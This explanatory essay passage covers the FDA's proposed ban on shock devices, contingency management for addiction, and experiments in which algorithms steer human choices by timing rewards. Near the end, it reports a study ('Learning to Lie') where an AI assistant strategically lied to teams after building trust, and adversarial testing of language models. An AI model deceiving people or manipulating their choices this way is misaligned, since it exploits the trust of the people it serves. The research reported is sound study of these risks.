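In December 2022, Congress amended the statute to let the FDA ban a device for one or more intended uses. A device that the FDA bans for one use no longer counts as legally marketed for that use. The amended law essentially matches Srinivasan's position. But Congress did not ban the GED, so the FDA had to propose a new ban.

The FDA published *Banned Devices; Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices* on March 26, 2024. The agency relied mainly on its earlier findings because the law had changed much more than the evidence. It had found five new studies, but the center's staff had written or co-written four of them, largely using data the FDA had already seen.

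The proposal again leaves out devices for other purposes, such as quitting smoking. The FDA reasons that a smoker usually gets a milder shock, can complain about side effects, and either controls the device or can withdraw consent immediately. A collar controlled by an AI agent would only partly fit this description, because the wearer can take it off but does not decide when it shocks them.

Two of the agency's arguments against the GED are weaker than they look. The first is that years of use are a sign that the device doesn't work. But the FDA's own definition of a durable effect includes a large, lasting reduction in both the behavior and the number of shocks in someone who still wears the device. The poor quality of the studies is a stronger objection.

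The second argument is that the center itself turns to gentler methods when the GED-4 fails, which suggests that those methods work even in the hardest cases. The FDA's main example is a program in which residents watch videos or listen to music for as long as they keep their hands in a holster. But a resident who takes a hand out also gets a shock. The program may show that rewards account for much of its effect, but it doesn't show that these residents could manage without shock.

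The FDA expects the ban to affect 51 to 54 people. It estimates that up to $15.7 million a year, or about $300,000 per resident, could move from the center to other facilities if residents leave. The center therefore has a large financial interest in the outcome, which is a good reason to want evidence from researchers who don't work there, though it doesn't make the center's clinical claims false.

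### The Massachusetts case

A separate case in Massachusetts concerned the 1987 consent decree, a settlement that requires a judge to approve shock for each resident. The decree also protects the center, because the state cannot simply withdraw permission.

State officials asked a probate court to end the decree. They had to show a significant change in the facts or the law, and they argued that the profession no longer accepted the GED as proper care. In June 2018, the judge ruled that the evidence "did not establish that there is a professional consensus" on the question, so the decree remained in force.

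The state's highest court upheld that decision on September 7, 2023. As the FDA points out, the court considered only whether the probate judge had abused her discretion, given the evidence she had at the time, all of it from 2016 or earlier. The court therefore did not endorse shock, and the state could presumably try again with newer evidence.

The FDA maintains that the Massachusetts decision has no legal or scientific bearing on its ban. This seems right legally, because a risk can be unreasonable even if experts disagree about it. But the agency's case relies partly on the claim that the field has stopped using shock, so the judge's finding has some relevance. The claim and the finding can both be true, since nearly all clinicians may have stopped using a treatment without agreeing that nobody should ever use it.

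The Massachusetts case also weakens one of the arguments in the federal ruling. Sentelle cited the state's "very active role" in regulating the center as a reason for the FDA to stay out. But by then Massachusetts had spent years trying to end the decree that limited its power to regulate the center.

### Divisions within the profession

Medical and behavioral organizations have mostly sided with the FDA. The American Academy of Pediatrics, for example, supported the agency in the 2021 case. ABAI was more divided, and its members had to overrule their own task force to oppose shock in a 2022 vote. The vote has no legal force, but it would have been useful evidence for the state in the Massachusetts case if it had come earlier.

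The task force's report has been useful to the FDA as well as to the center. Members spent two days at the center in July 2022, and the FDA draws heavily on what they learned there. The center still rarely carried out functional analyses, expected most residents to need the device for five to twenty years, and didn't seek the agreement of the residents themselves, even those with mild intellectual disabilities or none.

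The task force's case for shock depended on using it only as a last resort, and without functional analyses the center can't be confident that it is using shock that way. Someone could therefore accept the task force's case and still support a ban on shock as the center practices it.

### Disability organizations, the center and the parents

Every disability organization that spoke at the 2014 meeting supported a ban, except the center's parents' group. Their arguments often went beyond the FDA's. Disability Rights International, for example, called the practice torture. Susan Mizner of the ACLU compared the devices to cattle prods and called their use "simply barbaric". In 2024, Disability Rights California signed comments arguing that shock is not treatment and that every other program, including those for people with the most complex needs, manages without it.

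Some of these objections would apply even if shock worked perfectly, but the FDA's case depends on the evidence. A safer device or a convincing trial could in theory change the agency's position, though it probably would not satisfy people who believe that nobody should deliberately hurt a disabled person to control their behavior.

The center argued that the FDA had underestimated how dangerous the residents' behavior was and had exaggerated the number of comparable patients. It also called the ban arbitrary because other people could still use shock to treat addictions and bad habits. When the FDA replied that those people control their own devices, the center said that a parent or guardian consents for each resident, though the resident still has no control over the device.

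The parents' association opposed the ban in comments to the FDA. In the 2021 case, parents and the center argued together that practitioners, not a federal agency, should decide which patients a device is right for. That principle is reasonable when a patient can go to another doctor or stop the treatment, but it is less persuasive when one institution makes the device, prescribes it and employs the staff who administer the shocks.

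Almost everyone who opposed the ban had some connection to the center. This suggests that shock has little support elsewhere, but the same would be true if only those families had seen it work. Former residents were split. At the 2014 meeting, three spoke against a ban and two spoke for one, and another supported a ban in writing. These six chose to take part and cannot represent everyone who has worn the device, especially those who cannot speak.

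### Waiting for a final rule

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network was already urging the FDA to finish banning the devices almost ten years after the expert panel, in a letter excerpted in ASAN. Comments on the second proposal closed on May 28, 2024. The first target date for a final rule was reportedly October 2025. Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices Used On People With Developmental Disabilities* reported that the agency's agenda later listed May 2026, and that a government spokesman would say only that officials were considering the comments. The target then reportedly moved to November 2026.

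No decision had been reported by early December 2026. The rule, if issued, would give the center 30 days to stop using the devices on new residents and 180 days to move current ones to other treatment under a doctor's supervision. The center could go back to court. It could no longer win with the argument that succeeded in 2021, but the judges never ruled on its claims that the ban was arbitrary and unsupported by the evidence.

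## Contingency management: paying people for drug-free tests

Contingency management treats addiction by paying patients when a test shows no recent drug use. Thousands of people have taken part in trials of it, compared with five in the main study of SIBIS. It matters most for stimulants such as cocaine and methamphetamine, because the FDA has not approved any medication for addiction to them. The news organization Tradeoffs reports that more than three million Americans have such an addiction, and it dates the treatment to the 1980s.

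Patients typically give a sample at a clinic twice a week for several months. A negative test earns a voucher, a gift card or a chance to win a prize. The value rises with each consecutive negative test and usually drops back to the starting level after a lapse. Drugs reward people immediately, while the benefits of quitting may take months, so the payment gives abstinence an immediate reward too.

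### A schedule in numbers

Suppose a 12-week program tests patients twice a week. The first negative test pays $10, and each consecutive one after that pays $2 more than the last. A positive or missed test pays nothing and resets the next payment to $10. A run of *n* negative tests earns *n*² + 9*n* dollars in total.

| Results over 24 tests | Total earned | Cost of the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| All negative | $792 | none |
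| One lapse, at test 1 | $736 | $56 |
| One lapse, at test 12 | $472 | $320 |
| One lapse, at test 24 | $736 | $56 |

The twelfth payment would have been only $32, so a lapse there costs the patient ten times the missed payment. The reset therefore adds negative punishment to a treatment that people usually describe as pure reward. It also means the next negative test earns only $10, when someone who has relapsed may most need a reason to stop again. A program could soften the reset by restoring the old value after three negative tests. The patient who lapsed at test 12 would then earn $32 at test 16 and finish with $616.

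In the prize version, patients draw slips from a bowl and get more draws for a longer run of negative tests. If 50 of 100 slips pay nothing, 40 pay $1, nine pay $20 and one pays $100, a draw is worth $3.20 on average. Ten draws are then worth $32 on average, but about a third of the time none of them will pay more than a dollar. This is close to the variable-ratio schedule of a slot machine, except that patients don't stake their own money.

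Prizes usually cost less than vouchers. *Study Derives Optimal Payment Incentives for Contingency Management* (Psychiatric News, 2025) describes a review by Rash and colleagues, which found that effective programs for stimulant or opioid addiction paid a median of $128 a week in vouchers or $55 a week in prizes. The voucher schedule above averages $66 a week even for a patient who never lapses, so it may be too low.

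### Results during and after payment

The treatment works while the payments last. Pfund, Ginley and colleagues (2024), in *Contingency Management for Drug Use Disorders*, reviewed five meta-analyses covering 84 studies and about 11,000 participants. They based their estimates on the two they rated moderate in quality, since the other three were low or critically low. At the end of treatment, the effect on abstinence was *d* = 0.54, where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, the average patient in contingency management did better than about 71 percent of the comparison group.

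Results for stimulants may be better still. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder*, a meta-analysis, found an effect size of 0.70 on abstinence from stimulants, with statistically significant results in 18 of 22 studies. But a trial at two veterans' medical centers, described in *An implementation-focused process evaluation of an incentive intervention effectiveness trial*, found a benefit for patients dependent on alcohol but no significant benefit for those dependent on stimulants. The researchers suspected that these stimulant users had milder problems than those in earlier trials, and so had less room for improvement.

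Most of the benefit fades when the payments stop. Pfund and colleagues found an effect size of only 0.08 at follow-up, which would place the average treated patient ahead of 53 percent of the comparison group. The Center for Health Care Strategies (2025) summarizes a more favorable meta-analysis of 23 randomized trials, in which contingency management raised the odds of abstinence by 22 percent at a median of 24 weeks after treatment. If 30 percent of the comparison group were abstinent, about 34 percent of the treated group would be. This advantage is small, but many of the comparison patients had received other therapies, so it doesn't mean that treatment had almost no effect.

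Cochrane's *Do psychosocial treatments help people with stimulant use disorder?* reports a similar result from 64 trials. Adding a psychosocial treatment to usual care lengthened people's longest period of abstinence by 0.54 standard deviations. But the result depended on the measure. The review found little or no difference in whether people were abstinent at the point when treatment ended, and little or no clear difference in continuous abstinence at the longest follow-up. It pooled contingency management with talking therapies, which may have diluted the effect, but 27 of the 44 trials in its main comparison tested contingency management alone.

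One response to fading is to pay for longer. *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* describes a trial in which methadone patients who used cocaine gave more cocaine-free samples in weeks 24 to 36 when payments lasted 36 weeks instead of the standard 12. The 36-week group was still being paid then, so the result shows that payments can keep working for about eight months, but it doesn't show that abstinence continues after they end. In another trial described there, 12 weeks of payments improved results over an 18-month follow-up, and patients did best when they also had cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches how to handle cravings and risky situations.

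Even temporary abstinence might save lives. The University of Michigan's *Fewer deaths seen among veterans in incentive-based drug recovery* reports on 1,481 veterans who received contingency management and 1,481 similar veterans who did not. Over a year, 27 of the treated veterans and 46 of the others died, and the researchers estimated that treatment was associated with a 41 percent lower risk of death. The groups were matched rather than randomly assigned. Matching can make groups alike in age and diagnosis, but veterans willing to come in regularly for tests may also have been more determined to quit. The treated veterans were also more likely to have a psychiatric hospital stay, which may have protected some of them.

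### Testing and paying by phone

Few patients receive contingency management. The Veterans Administration adopted it earlier than most of the country, yet only about 1 percent of 93,960 veterans with stimulant use disorder received it within a year of their first visit, according to the Recovery Research Institute's *Who receives contingency management for stimulant use disorder?* Two clinic visits a week are hard for someone without a car, and clinics need staff to run the tests and hand out the rewards.

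An app can let people take drug tests without travelling to a clinic. Hallgren, Duncan and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility, Engagement, and Usability of a Remote, Smartphone-Based Contingency Management Program*, tried a version of DynamiCare, a commercial program, with people who used methamphetamine. About twice a week, at random times, the app asked participants to film themselves taking a saliva test. Company staff still watched the video to check the person's identity, the procedure and the result, then loaded any reward onto a debit card.

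The results were disappointing. Of the 28 people who enrolled, 15 finished the setup, which took about a month on average. Those 15 completed 35 percent of the tests the app requested, and only 12 percent of the requested tests showed abstinence. One participant passed almost every test and others passed none. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the program helped. The program also paid only $8.42 for a first negative test, or about $17 a week before any increase for a streak, far below the $128 typical of effective voucher programs. Most participants had severe addictions.

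Other studies of apps look better but have serious weaknesses:

- Zhang and Hardcastle (2025), in *Digital Contingency Management for Substance Use Disorder Treatment*, compared 66 app users with 59 other patients over 12 months. App users had negative or medically expected results on 92 percent of urine tests, against 85 percent, and attended 69 percent of appointments, against 50 percent. The clinics ran the urine tests, while the app used GPS to confirm attendance. Intake staff alternated between the groups, but they offered the app to one patient and put the next in the comparison group without asking. Patients who would have refused the app could therefore end up only in the comparison group.
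- Marino, Karns-Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Smartphone App–Based Contingency Management and Opioid Use Disorder Treatment Outcomes*, followed 600 opioid patients. Those who chose to use an app reported fewer days of opioid use and stayed in treatment longer, but they may have been more motivated from the start.
- A randomized trial of DynamiCare with 124 people, described in *Digital mental health tools for use by individuals in opioid use recovery*, found that app users attended more often and, after the second month, were more likely to hand in urine tests. Those are useful results, though neither is abstinence.
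- Muhlner, DeFlavio and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstration of an app-delivered digital therapeutic program for methamphetamine use disorder*, tested a program called Affect, which combines rewards with counseling. Of 49 people, 27 completed the eight weeks. A month later, 56 percent of those who responded reported no recent methamphetamine use, according to *Digital health interventions for people who use methamphetamine*, but only 16 had responded. That makes nine people out of the original 49.

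A trial now under way should provide much better evidence. It will randomly assign 270 people with stimulant use disorder to a year-long DynamiCare program or a sham app that takes similar time and effort, according to AI Analytics' *Decentralized clinical trial of contingency management digital therapeutic*. Tundra Space's *Decentralized Clinical Trial of Contingency Management Digital Therapeutic* gives a completion date of August 2027. Until then, the strong evidence for contingency management comes mostly from programs with staff and clinics, so it isn't strong evidence for the apps.

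### Algorithms that choose the payments

Most of these apps follow a schedule that people wrote. *Optimizing Contingency Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead used machine learning to search for a better one. Using data from past trials, the researchers let the algorithm vary the chance of winning on each draw and how quickly the number of draws grew. They trained it to improve treatment outcomes within a budget. The best schedule increased the rewards rapidly in the middle of treatment, and the researchers estimated that it would improve outcomes by 32 percent at the same cost.

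No patient had followed that schedule, so the researchers used off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under old rules to estimate how a new one would perform. The estimate is less reliable if few past patients received rewards like those the algorithm recommends, because a handful of people can then largely determine the result. The 32 percent estimate is a good reason to test the schedule in a trial before relying on it.

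Algorithms can also set a different payment for each person. *An Adaptive Optimization Approach to Personalized Financial Incentives* (2023) describes a weight-loss system that models each participant's weekly decisions and uses the model to divide a limited budget among them. The paper reports more success for significantly less money. In addiction treatment, a similar system might offer $5 to a patient who would quit for that amount and much more to one who keeps relapsing. That could be efficient, but the first patient might reasonably find it unfair, and some patients might learn that a relapse raises the next offer.

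*Using Dynamic Incentives to Encourage Abstinence in a Drug Epidemic* (Dizon-Ross, Waite and Zucker, 2021) is a registered 12-week trial that pays people for drug-free saliva tests taken by phone. According to J-PAL's *Encouraging Abstinence Behavior in a Drug Epidemic*, the trial compares two payment schedules that adjust over time. Neither description mentions AI, and no completed trial appears to have used AI to set or time payments for drug abstinence.

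### Safeguards and the anti-kickback rules

Hallgren and colleagues' program had the usual safeguards. Participants had to say that they wanted to reduce or stop their methamphetamine use. The saliva test had a fixed cutoff, so a staff member who disliked a patient could not just decide that the patient had failed. Payments ended after 12 weeks, and no one could earn more than $280, a limit later raised to $420. The debit card did not work in bars or liquor stores. The payment rules were set in advance, so a patient could work out what the next test was worth and notice if the program paid too little.

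However, the target did not always match the patients' own goals. A quarter of those who enrolled wanted to cut down rather than quit, but the program paid only for abstinence. Someone who went from using every day to using twice a week might have earned nothing for most tests.

The limits on the value of incentives come more from concern about fraud than about patients. US anti-kickback law makes it a crime to pay for business that a federal health program will reimburse. Without such a law, a clinic could pay people to keep turning up and bill the government for each visit. Federal officials also set an annual limit of $75 on incentives to patients, which would cover about four days at $128 a week. Many practitioners considered that limit too small to work, according to the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association (2023).

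The rules have since loosened. In December 2020, the inspector general of the US health department issued new exceptions for rewards that help patients engage with their care. The American Society of Addiction Medicine (2020) complained that the exceptions left out cash and gift cards, even though the inspector general recognized contingency management as the most effective treatment for stimulant addiction. In March 2022, the same office approved one company's app, which paid patients through a debit card and could exceed the $500 cap in the new exceptions, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *OIG Approves Arrangement That Provides Cash Equivalents to Patients*. The company did not bill federal health programs itself. The law firm Reed Smith adds that the company's fees were consistent with market value and did not depend on referrals, so it had less reason to pay people to get unnecessary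 treatment.

The federal agency that funds addiction services has also raised its limit on incentives, and several states are testing the treatment through Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. This history shows that a cap that prevents fraud can also keep the reward too small to help anyone.

### Coercion and motivation

Paying patients is not coercion in the ordinary sense of threatening to make someone worse off, though some critics think it is coercive. A patient who turns down a gift card is no worse off than before. But an offer can still put pressure on a poor person, and 17 of the 24 people who completed Hallgren and colleagues' first questionnaire received food assistance. They ignored most of the tests they could have been paid for, which suggests that the pressure was weak. Larger payments would be harder to turn down. That would be more troubling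 if the payments rewarded something against the patient's interests than if they rewarded staying off a drug the patient had come to the clinic for help with.

*Can Hawaiʻi Kick Meth With Gift Cards And 2-Day Jail Stays?* (Hill, 2026) reports that Hawaii is considering both immediate rewards and brief jail stays for people who use methamphetamine. If a positive test can send someone to jail, a gift card for a negative one doesn't make the program voluntary. The Network for Public Health Law notes that contingency management usually treats abstinence as an end in itself, which conflicts with harm reduction, an approach that tries to make drug use less dangerous whether or not people stop. It considers the two compatible if the treatment is voluntary and doesn't punish people.

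Another objection is that payment weakens a person's own reasons for quitting. Someone who starts getting paid for an activity may come to see the money as the reason for doing it and lose interest when the money stops, which psychologists call the overjustification effect. In *Contingency Management Saves Lives*, Coughlin and Lin (2025) reply that patients who receive payments show as much internal motivation as comparison patients, or more. Coughlin led the study of veterans' deaths, and both researchers openly campaign for the treatment, but the follow-up data support their main point. If payment seriously damaged motivation, paid patients should do worse than others once the money stops. On average they do slightly better. Payment could still weaken motivation somewhat, with the benefits of a few months without drugs offsetting the effect in that average, and this might help explain why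 the advantage shrinks so much.

Critics also worry that patients will spend the money on drugs. Coughlin and Lin cite research in which people paid in cash or its equivalent used no more drugs than people who received other rewards, and often spent the money on groceries and bills. The payment schedule also discourages buying drugs, because a patient who buys them with Monday's payment is likely to lose Thursday's.

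## Experiments in which an algorithm sets rewards to steer choices

Patients in contingency management know which behavior earns the money, and most want to change, but participants in several online experiments did not know that anyone was trying to influence their choices. They chose repeatedly between two options for one-cent rewards. An algorithm had to assign both options the same number of rewards, so it could steer people toward one option only by timing the rewards. People chose that option about 70 percent of the time.

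### Training one network against another

On each of 100 trials, a person picks the left or right square on a screen and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the algorithm decides whether each square will pay. Both may pay on the same trial, or neither, but the person sees only the result for the square they picked. One square is the target, but the algorithm must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 trials, so someone who picked at random would collect about 25 of the 50.

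Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built their algorithm in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using records of 484 people who had already done the task without an adversary.
2. They froze that network and had it play the part of a person while they trained a second network, the "adversary", to place the rewards. The adversary's training signal rose each time the simulated person picked the target. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than the researchers could have run with real people.
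3. They tested the adversary on 157 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. As each person played, the first network kept a running summary of their choices and rewards, and the adversary used it to place the next rewards.

The human participants picked the target on 70 percent of trials, compared with 76.4 percent for the simulated people. The researchers suggest that the gap may reflect differences between the two groups of human participants. Another possible reason is that a network trained on ordinary play may be worse at predicting how people react to the unusual reward sequences an adversary produces. The machine-designed schedule for contingency management has the same weakness, but Dezfouli and colleagues tested their adversary on people.

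### How timing can hide a reward

Researchers often describe this kind of learning with a model called Q-learning. It gives each square a value, V, which represents how much the person expects it to pay. After each choice, the value of the chosen square moves toward the result:

new V = V + a × (r − V)

Here r is 1 for a reward and 0 for no reward, and a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, four rewards in a row raise a square's value from 0 to 0.20, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59. The value of the other square does not change, because the person has learned nothing about it. *Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction* uses the same kind of update to model players in a competitive game.

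A second formula, called softmax, converts the values into a probability. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* uses it to model people who have to predict which of two events comes next. If T is the value of the target and O the value of the other square, the chance of picking the target is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (T − O)))

The slope, b, sets how strongly choices follow the difference in value. At a slope of 0, the person picks at random, and at a very high slope, they almost always pick the square with the higher value.

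Suppose the target's value is 0.6, the other square's value is 0 and the slope is 3. Then the probability that the person chooses the target is P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.8)), or about 86 percent. If the algorithm places a reward on the other square, the person has a 14 percent chance of finding it. If it could place all 25 of that square's rewards at such moments, the person would find three or four of them, compared with 12 or 13 if it placed them when the person was undecided. The algorithm also leaves the other square empty when the person is likely to try it, so most of their visits there go unrewarded.

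If the person finds a reward on the other square, that square's value rises to 0.2 and the chance of picking the target falls to 77 percent. The budget of 25 rewards is also too small to keep the target's value at 0.6 for 100 trials. If the target gave a reward steadily on one trial in four, its value would hover around 0.25, and the person would pick it about 68 percent of the time even if the other square's value stayed at zero. The learner in this example is invented, but the example shows why an algorithm has to ration its rewards.

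Dezfouli and colleagues looked at simulated games to see how their adversary did this. In one game, it rewarded the target continuously at first and then only occasionally, which saved rewards without much effect on the choices. When the simulated person chose the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Another simulated person tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary placed a reward on the other square on the trial right after each of these visits, when the person had already gone back.

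The tactics depended on whom the adversary had trained against. The researchers also trained one against simulated Q-learners, then swapped the two adversaries:

| | Target choices by simulated people | Target choices by simulated Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary trained against simulated people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Adversary trained against simulated Q-learners | 58.1% | 73.8% |

An adversary with the wrong model of its subject therefore did only slightly better than chance. The results also suggest that people do not learn quite as the formulas describe. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* that the usual update may be too simple because it is linear. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) question in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* whether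 a handful of running values can summarize everything a person has learned. The adversary didn't need the correct formula, though, because the first network had learned from people's actual choices.

### Causing mistakes and gaining trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method on two other tasks. In the first, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose which 35 of the 350 trials showed the rare shape. It set no rewards and received no information about how a particular person was responding.

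The adversary put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people in the training data had made more mistakes. It also spread some across the task, since bunching them all at the end would probably have made people more alert. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the shapes came at random, an increase of 23 percent but only about two mistakes per person. The analysis left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the result applies to people who were paying reasonable attention.

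The other task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units worth a cent each and could invest some of them with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary then returned none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the tripled sum.

One version of the adversary aimed to make as much money as possible. It repaid generously at first, returning up to 75 percent when someone had invested very little. Once people invested more, it cut the repayments sharply, and it returned nothing in the last round. It played with 209 people and earned significantly more than a player that repaid at random.

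A second version was trained to produce a fair outcome, using a signal that depended only on the gap between the two players' total earnings at the end. If a person invests 10 of their 20 units, the adversary receives 30 and can return 10, leaving both with 20. If the person invests all 20, it can return 30 of the 60, leaving both with 30. But if the person invests fewer than 5, they keep more than the adversary receives, and no repayment can close the gap. The fair version therefore also depended on people investing, and it too repaid generously in the early rounds. Its 155 partners invested more as the game went on, and the gap in earnings was smaller than with random repayments.

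Both versions began by building trust, so a person a few rounds into the game would have had trouble telling which one they were playing. The researchers knew which was which because they had chosen the training signals.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

The two-square task comes from a competition announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). The competition aimed to find out whether mathematical models steer people better than psychological intuition does. Dan and Loewenstein called the use of models choice engineering and the use of intuition choice architecture, a term also used for "nudges" such as making organ donation the default. Entrants could submit a static schedule, which fixed every reward in advance, or a dynamic one, which reacted to each person's choices.

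There are about 6 × 10<sup>46</sup> possible static schedules. With a good model of the chooser, a computer can search for one that should work well. Dan and Loewenstein demonstrated this on a simulated Q-learner. An intuitive schedule, with the target's rewards all at the start and the other option's all at the end, led it to choose the target 55 percent of the time. A schedule designed for a Q-learner raised that to 64 percent, and a dynamic version raised it to 70 percent. But a static schedule designed for a different model, CATIE, reached only 53 percent, below the intuitive schedule.

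People differed from the simulated Q-learner. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule was based on CATIE and did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. CATIE, a model Plonsky had helped to design, combines several tendencies, including following trends, repeating earlier choices and exploring.

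Yet *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) also reports that its authors' algorithm, RaCaS, which was based on intuition, outperformed every other entry. The competition tested 3,521 people across all the algorithms. The 262 who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, more than twice as often as the other option.

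The two claims are compatible if they refer to different tracks. Dan and Loewenstein had planned to judge static and dynamic schedules separately. RaCaS was dynamic, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe a 2023 paper by the organizers as an account of the static track. Most likely, the CATIE schedule won the static track and RaCaS had the highest score overall. The reported differences between RaCaS and the best static schedule imply that the static schedule reached about 65 percent.

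This doesn't show that intuition beats mathematics, because RaCaS had the advantage of reacting to each choice. Models may have a small advantage over intuition when the schedule is fixed, but the competition didn't clearly establish one. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, says that their best static schedule, also based on intuition, reached about 64 percent, which was not significantly different from the static winner's result.

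Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary also reacted to each choice, and its result of 70 percent on the same task was almost identical to that of RaCaS. So machine learning steered people no more strongly than a rule two doctoral students wrote by hand. The advantage of machine learning was that the researchers could apply one method to three different tasks without first working out a psychological trick for each.

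### How RaCaS used patterns

RaCaS stands for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". Its designers had noticed that colleagues who tried their static schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic. The designers guessed that people would keep choosing an option that seemed to follow a pattern, even if the pattern earned them nothing extra.

At first, every second choice of the target earned a reward. From the 12th trial, every third choice did, then every fourth and later every fifth, before the requirement eased again near the end. If the person tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they settled on the target again. Someone who picked the target ten times in a row without a reward got an easier pattern. RaCaS placed the other option's rewards on trials when the target was also due to earn a reward, or saved them for the final trials.

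The designers entered two slightly different versions, which reached 70.4 and 69.2 percent. Together with the 2020 experiment, these results are good evidence that an algorithm can steer choices in this task. But the designers say they cannot tell why RaCaS worked. People may like being able to predict rewards, feel more in control, or dislike the risk of the other option. The pattern of rewards may also have mattered less than hiding them, which the 2020 adversary also did. Researchers could test this by keeping the number of rewards the same but making their timing irregular.

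RaCaS was close to a fixed-ratio schedule with a changing ratio, and people learned to expect the next reward. The result complicates the popular idea that people get hooked because rewards are unpredictable. Skinner's variable-ratio schedules produce a great deal of responding, but RaCaS suggests that a predictable schedule can also keep people choosing one option when they could easily click on another.

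People earned slightly less by following the pattern. Those who faced RaCaS collected about 25 rewards, no more than they could have expected from choosing at random. Within that group, people who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28, while everyone else collected 24.6, a difference worth about three cents.

### Larger stakes and longer contact

Participants had little reason to resist steering that cost them three cents. They received a flat 40 cents plus whatever they won, and because the squares were interchangeable, they had no prior preference for the algorithm to overcome. The effect would probably be smaller for someone choosing a bank or deciding when to go to bed, who has more to lose, can ask a friend and may already know what they want. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis that corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and put the average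 effect of nudges at 0.04 standard deviations. By the same kind of measure, the effect of RaCaS was 1.16.

The experiments could instead underestimate what a real system can do. A company doesn't have to reward the option it wants people to avoid as much as the one it prefers. It may also have years of data on each customer, while the adversary had at most 100 choices from each person. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues consider their result a lower bound because they made several design decisions arbitrarily. It may be a lower bound for this task, but not necessarily for decisions people care about.

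The researchers also fixed the target square in advance, and the trained adversary, unlike some feeds and chatbots, did not keep learning from the people who used it. People might learn to outwit a system that stays the same. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of using machine learning to design economic rules, warns that such systems may not hold up against people who act strategically. It adds that people who know their behavior will serve as training data may change it to influence the final rules. Participants in the two-square task were unlikely to try this, because they did not know that the algorithm had a target.

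### Steering groups and teams

More recent experiments have used similar methods with groups. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an algorithm to benefit the people it steered. In their game, a planner divides a shared pool of money among four players, who can keep their share or return some of it. Returned money grows by 40 percent, so the pool lasts only if players return enough.

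The researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, first trained networks to imitate human players and then trained the planner on these imitations. They trained it to maximize the total amount the players kept over the whole game, so it did best when the pool lasted. In the first experiment, 640 people played in groups of four, with 40 groups under the trained planner and 120 under rules the researchers had written. Players under the planner made about 150 percent more than those under the best of these rules, and they shared the money more equally. The planner often stopped giving money to players who had given back too little, but only briefly. More than a third of the games under the planner ended with all four players still receiving money, compared with none under the best hand-written rule.

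Koster and colleagues then studied the planner's behavior and wrote a simpler rule that imitated it. The simpler rule worked as well, and players liked it better. This is encouraging for regulators, because it suggests that engineers can sometimes use machine learning to discover a good rule and then replace the network with a version an inspector can read.

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, tested an AI assistant with the opposite aim. Twenty-five teams of three students answered trivia questions with help from the assistant. In each round, the players divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team then scored the points given to anyone with the right answer. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75 percent of the time. For the next 15 rounds, it chose when to lie, using a model of how its answers would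 affect the team's trust.

The assistant steered people with answers rather than rewards, but it had the same problem as the money-making adversary in the trust game, because it had to be right often enough for people to keep listening. The researchers tried one model based on psychology and another that a network learned from data. Assistants using either model harmed the teams, although players trusted the assistant less as its mistakes accumulated. The later version of *Learning to Lie* adds that the psychological model predicted trust almost as well as the learned one. A fairly simple theory of people was also almost as useful as a network in the Choice Engineering Competition.

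Language models can also be steered. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 against adversaries in a two-option task and a trust game. Each model had its own weaknesses, including rigid strategies. Much more capable models have since replaced all four, so the specific weaknesses may no longer exist. But the study raises the possibility that a seller could use well-timed rewards to steer an AI agent that shops on someone's behalf.

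### Detecting steering from behavior logs

*Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 workshop paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes a way to detect this kind of steering from records of what people chose and received. They fit a neural network with only four internal units to a person's behavior. Then they calculate where the person's preference would settle (a fixed point) if the same event kept happening, such as picking the first square and getting nothing.

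In the two-square task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 under an adversary. If these figures are log-odds, as the paper's units suggest, they correspond to a 44 percent and a 75 percent chance of picking the same square again. After many unrewarded choices, a person in ordinary play would be slightly more likely to switch than stay, while a person steered by the adversary would mostly stay. George and colleagues found no significant change in how people responded to rewards. The greater persistence after unrewarded choices fits the adversary's use of occasional rewards, since animals trained with occasional rewards also persist when the rewards stop.

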